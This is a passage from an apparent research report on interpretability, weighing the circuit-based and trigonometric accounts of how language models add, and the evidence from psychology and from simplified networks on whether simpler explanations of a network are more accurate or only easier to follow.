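Language models can add although nobody programs them to, and two research teams have given different accounts of how they do it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, their main model, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of performance on prompts the model answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for good performance.

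Many of these neurons responded to patterns that a person can recognise. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when one of the numbers in the question was even. The researchers listed such patterns and matched a neuron to one if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those that fit the pattern. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. On their account, the model does arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb rather than by using a single method. Each rule slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the correct answer usually gets the highest total.

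Ablations support this account. Removing all the neurons for one rule hurt performance more on prompts the rule applied to than on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero throughout the part of training the researchers examined. The rules developed gradually over that period, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier, tidier method.

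Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a much neater mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which are the same models or close relatives. The models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by combining angles in this way, a method called the Clock algorithm.

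To test the representation, the researchers took a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the model's activations for that number with values calculated for the right one from the line and circles. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for the right number. A standard statistical summary with the same number of components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. They also found that a few attention heads bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

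The Clock account is much shorter than a list of 3,200 neurons, but it leaves more out. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the models combine the angles, which is the central step. When they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. GPT-J also gets only 80.5% of these additions right, whereas an exact Clock algorithm would get them all right.

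The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron takes input from the circle with a period of 100 and responds most strongly at 165. With a suitable threshold, it will be active for answers from 150 to 180, just like the neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe. It will also be active from 50 to 80, unless information from the line suppresses it. A neuron that responds to even numbers could likewise take input from the circle with a period of 2. The model would then build many of its rules of thumb from the circles.

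Both teams allow for this. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier evidence of such periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the Clock algorithm could be one method among several, and that the representation of the sum matters less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They also point out that even among one-layer networks trained only on modular addition, some appear to use the Clock algorithm and others a rival called Pizza.

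Length is a poor basis for choosing between these accounts. The Clock account captures a regularity that a list of neurons would miss, but it omits contributions that the list includes. Both accounts also reflect researchers' choices. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined their categories of rules, and Kantamneni and Tegmark included the circle with a period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

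### Spare and fractured parts

The arithmetic results also show how much the parts of a mechanism can overlap. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the relevant prompts fell by an average of only 29 percentage points, from 95%. One reason is that several unrelated rules support each answer, so the others still raise its score. Another is that some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their rule, so removing them has less effect.

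The overlapping rules of thumb are all active in the intact model, whereas GPT-2's backup heads may contribute little until something else fails. An explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour needs to include the overlapping rules. It can leave out the backup heads, but it will then make wrong predictions about ablations.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce a more disorderly kind of redundancy. In a "fractured" representation, the network splits information that it could have stored as one piece. The separate pieces also become "entangled" with others, so behaviours that should be independent affect one another. For example, a language model might learn to form plurals separately for animals and for tools, and use some of the same machinery for animal plurals and the past tense. Its output could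 be perfect, but changing how it forms the plural of "dog" might also change how it forms "walked", without changing how it forms "hammers".

If the hypothesis is right, the simplest mechanism that fits a network's outputs will often be wrong, because it will contain a single plural rule that the network doesn't have. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops the same point: two representations can produce the same results on ordinary data but different results after an intervention. Someone who suspects fracturing should therefore test whether changing one supposed use of a rule also changes the others. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize a general tendency, which doesn't imply that every representation is fractured. The shared number circles in three language models suggest that at least some are fairly orderly.

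### What prior over mechanisms this supports

There is good evidence that a function's prior probability halves with each extra bit of complexity, at least in small classification networks with ordinary starting weights. These studies provide no evidence that a similar rule holds for mechanisms. Describing the rules-of-thumb account with 20 bits for each of its 3,200 neurons would take 64,000 bits. If each bit halved the prior probability, the account would start out 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than one of negligible length. Such a prior would be badly wrong if language models often combine thousands of small contributions, as the ablations suggest they do in arithmetic.

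A better starting point is the volume of weight settings that produce a mechanism, since training is more likely to find mechanisms with a larger volume. This criterion still penalises mechanisms that need very precise weights, but, as the example with two paths showed, it doesn't penalise spreading a job over several parts. Volume is only a rough guide, however, because training doesn't choose settings at random, and researchers can't yet measure the volume for each rival mechanism in a large network.

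The right prior also depends on the kind of network. If the training objective includes the network's length in bits under some code, a prior based on that code is reasonable. If the network was trained to have few connections, a preference for circuits with few connections is justified. For a small network trained on one exact task, we can reasonably expect a fairly tidy mechanism, but the prior should divide its probability among the tidy mechanisms that training is known to produce, such as Clock and Pizza, and leave some for approximate versions, such as a leaky counter.

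The evidence suggests that language models with ordinary training have some compact shared structure along with many partial, overlapping contributions. A researcher who finds a small circuit can reasonably believe that it produces part of the behavior being studied, but should initially doubt that it produces all of it. This conclusion rests mainly on studies of arithmetic in a few models with at most 70 billion parameters, and other tasks or much larger models could be different.

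## Tests of whether simple explanations are accurate or only easy to follow

People may find a short explanation of a network convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. Two kinds of experiment can separate an explanation's appeal from its accuracy. Psychologists can tell people how common each possible cause is and see whether they still prefer the simple explanation. Interpretability researchers can simplify part of a network, confirm that it behaves the same on familiar inputs, and then test whether it still does on unfamiliar ones.

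### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to choose the most satisfying explanation for an alien's two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, and nothing else causes either symptom. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

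Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two varied between groups of 18 students. If 268 aliens have one of those two diseases and 280 have the other, and the diseases are independent, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens should have both. Having both is then twice as likely as having the single disease. The table shows five of the eight groups.

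| Aliens with each of the other two diseases | Expected to have both | Students choosing the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 195 and 214 | 56 | 89% |
| 250 and 220 | 73 | 61% |
| 268 and 280 | 100 | 67% |
| 610 and 620 | 504 | 39% |

Lombrozo estimated from all eight groups that most students would not choose the two-disease answer until it was about four times as likely as the single disease. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 6. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main reason students preferred the single disease. Most could solve a similar probability problem, and those who could were not significantly more likely to choose two diseases.

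The preference also seems to have affected what people remembered. In another experiment, students watched test results for individual aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of aliens. When having two diseases was twice as likely as having the single disease, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among the others. When having two diseases was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not significant on its own, but the effect was clear when the two groups were combined.

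The students' preference for the single disease largely disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for them. When the table showed 250 aliens with one of the other two diseases and 220 with the second, 61% of students chose the single disease. Only 17% of a new group chose it after being told that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. People therefore seem to use simplicity mainly as a substitute for probabilities they don't have or haven't worked out.

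### Which causes people count

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes in total or fewer unexplained causes. In one scenario, an alien's symptoms appear only if it has both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease. It may have developed each independently, or Hummel's disease may have caused both. The explanation with Hummel's disease has three causes instead of two, but it leaves only one unexplained. Across four experiments, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total.

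The usual way of counting the parts of a circuit may therefore be a poor guide even to what people find simple. Suppose one account of a behaviour has two attention heads acting independently, and another adds a third head that drives both. The first account has fewer parts, but if people judge accounts of circuits as they judge diagnoses, they will prefer the second.

Other studies have found that people often like complex explanations. In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate everyday explanations, many of them from an online forum where users ask for simple answers. People preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. In 2023 Zemla and colleagues reported that describing how causes produce their effects made people favour complex explanations more. Samuel Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable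 to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the data well. The 2019 and 2023 studies used tasks with the same basic structure as the alien disease task, according to *Inside Ockham's Razor*, so the findings don't differ only because some studies used laboratory puzzles and others used everyday questions.

Readers may be too easily impressed by an elaborate circuit diagram or a neat one, but their reaction is not evidence about the network.

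### When a preference for one cause is reasonable

A preference for simplicity can be a sound rule when nobody knows the base rates. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may assume diseases are rare, which would make one disease generally more likely than two. Suppose each of three diseases independently affects a share *p* of the population. The odds of having only the first disease, as against only the other two, are

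*p*(1 − *p*)² : *p*²(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) : *p*.

If each disease affects one alien in 15, the odds are 14 to 1 in favour of the single disease. If each affects half the population, the odds are even. If each affects three-quarters, they are 3 to 1 in favour of two diseases.

This supports the choices of students who had no base rates, but not of those who had them and still chose an unlikely answer. It also shows that how the rule applies to a neural network depends on how many parts contribute to a behaviour. If few do, an explanation with one part is a good first guess. If most contribute a little, as many neurons seem to in language models' arithmetic, the rule favours explanations with more parts. A researcher can't learn which case applies from experience with rare diseases or broken clocks.

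### Simplified networks on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simple explanations directly on neural networks. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

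The first layer seems to work out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses that depth to attend to the latest unmatched bracket. To decide where to attend, the second layer compares lists of numbers attached to each position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the lists varied most.
- They sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster.
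- They left the lists alone but put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position.

With only four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones, where the original remained nearly perfect. Clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone relying on these simplified versions would have underestimated how well the original handled new inputs.

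The third simplification, by contrast, would have led a researcher to overestimate the original. It matched the original on both familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Because the direction of the error depends on the kind of simplification, there is no general correction.

The few directions with the most variation seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. Those facts were enough for the simplified model to handle most familiar strings, but the original model also used finer distinctions. With eight directions, the simplified model failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

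Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often in the new languages. The gap was largest when the next character was part of a name that had appeared earlier in the code. When they simplified one head that seems to copy such names, the model agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java and as few as 61% in another language. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because real code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

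These experiments count against the claim that the simpler of two tied explanations is more likely to hold up on new inputs. The four-direction version matched the full model almost exactly on familiar strings, but choosing it for its simplicity would have led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar ones. The result doesn't show that every simple explanation will fail. Friedman and colleagues used small models and chose the directions and clusters using only training data. They think that including unfamiliar inputs might have reduced some of the gaps. By contrast, the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparsely connected model correctly predicted an error on long lists.

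### Whether more detail helps

Researchers have also varied how long an explanation of a single neuron or feature can be. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) used logical formulas, such as "water or river, and not blue", to describe 512 neurons in an image model. When each formula could contain only one concept, 42% of the concepts found were unique to one neuron. With up to three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique. Single-concept labels therefore missed differences between neurons, although a unique formula isn't necessarily accurate.

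Even the best short formula may leave out part of what a neuron does. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives a method for finding the best formula of a given length, and suggests that some neurons' behaviour would probably need longer formulas, which are harder to read. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations, which most descriptions are based on, account for only a very small part of its causal effect. The inputs that activate a neuron more weakly are often quite different from those that activate it most. The paper proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, which takes longer to state but covers more of the neuron's activation range.

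Making English descriptions longer has helped only a little. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, asked a language model to describe 2,240 SAE features under three different word limits. A second language model used each description to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

| Word limit requested | Average words written | Exactly right order |
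|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

Descriptions that were 54% longer raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The features that contribute most to the activations scored four to five points lower than the others at every length, so a shortage of words doesn't explain why they are hard to describe.

The effect of length also depends on the model being explained. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) limited descriptions to ten words and had a language model predict each feature's activations from them. The limit lowered the correlation between predicted and real activations for Apertus-8B but made little difference for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

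Scores for individual descriptions are very noisy. For one feature, the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", scored 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01 on three random samples of text, where 1 is perfect. The length of the test passages can also affect scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that one automated scorer's scores were 0.084 higher on average with 17-token passages than with 64-token passages. A slightly better score for a longer description of one feature is therefore very weak evidence that the description is more accurate, although averages over thousands of features are more reliable.

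Extra detail can also be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes earlier work on plain-language accounts of activations, in which evidence supported claims about the general theme more often than specific claims. For example, "this is about medicine" is more likely to be right than "this is about a patient's second heart operation". The shorter account is safer because it claims less, which is the reasoning behind the razor of silence discussed earlier in this report. The model's own representation may still be more specific than that account.

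### Short in English, long in the network's terms

An explanation can be short in English and long in terms of the units a network uses, or the reverse. Suppose a network works with the numbers 0 to 12 and places them around a circle with 13 positions. Adding 1 to a number moves it five positions round, so 0 is at position 0, 1 is at 5, 2 is at 10 and 3 is at 2. A researcher finds that a neuron is active for 0, 1, 3 and 6 and inactive for 7, 9, 10 and 12. Two explanations fit all eight results:

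- The neuron is active for the numbers from 0 to 6.
- The neuron is active for positions 0 to 5 on the circle, which hold the numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 11.

Someone who thinks in ordinary ranges can state the first explanation by giving its two ends, which takes 2 × log₂ 13 = 7.4 bits. The second isn't a range, so its shortest description is a yes or no for each number, which takes 13 bits. In a code based on the circle, the second explanation takes 7.4 bits because it is a single arc, and the first takes 13 bits because its numbers are scattered around the circle.

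If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the first code favours the range by about 48 to 1, and the second favours the arc by the same amount. The two explanations make different predictions for 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11, so at most one is right. With only 13 numbers, the researcher can test the rest, but in a language model many inputs will always remain untested. If the neuron reads its input from the circle, the network's code gives the better guess. But a researcher has to discover that code first, and choosing between rival sets of features often means choosing between such codes.

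People can also learn the network's terms. Once a reader knows about the circle, "positions 0 to 5" is as easy to say as "0 to 6". Part of the difference between the two codes therefore depends on what the reader knows, and an explanation that seems complicated may seem simple once the reader learns the right concepts.

There is some direct evidence that the two kinds of length differ, but it comes from mathematical formulas, not neural networks. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) measured how much detail a plain-language explanation needed to describe a formula faithfully. The amount of detail had a correlation of only 0.28 with the formula's size, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. The formulas were all fairly small, which may have weakened the correlation.

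Sparsity can likewise reflect what readers need. Zhang and Wang require SAE features to be sparse because nobody could use an explanation with a thousand active features, even if each had a clear meaning. They keep this requirement separate from those about whether the features match the right concepts.

A description can be efficient for a network even if a person learns little from it. A natural language autoencoder uses one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that the descriptions consist of four or five short fragments and the score depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

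*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, accounted for 64% of the variation in the activations, against about 80% for the full system. A quotation can therefore supply much of what the reconstructor needs, because the reconstructor is a second copy of the model and can process the words much as the original did. A person who reads the same quotation learns what text the model had just processed, but not how the model interpreted it. Other tests in the paper suggest that this isn't yet a major problem in practice.
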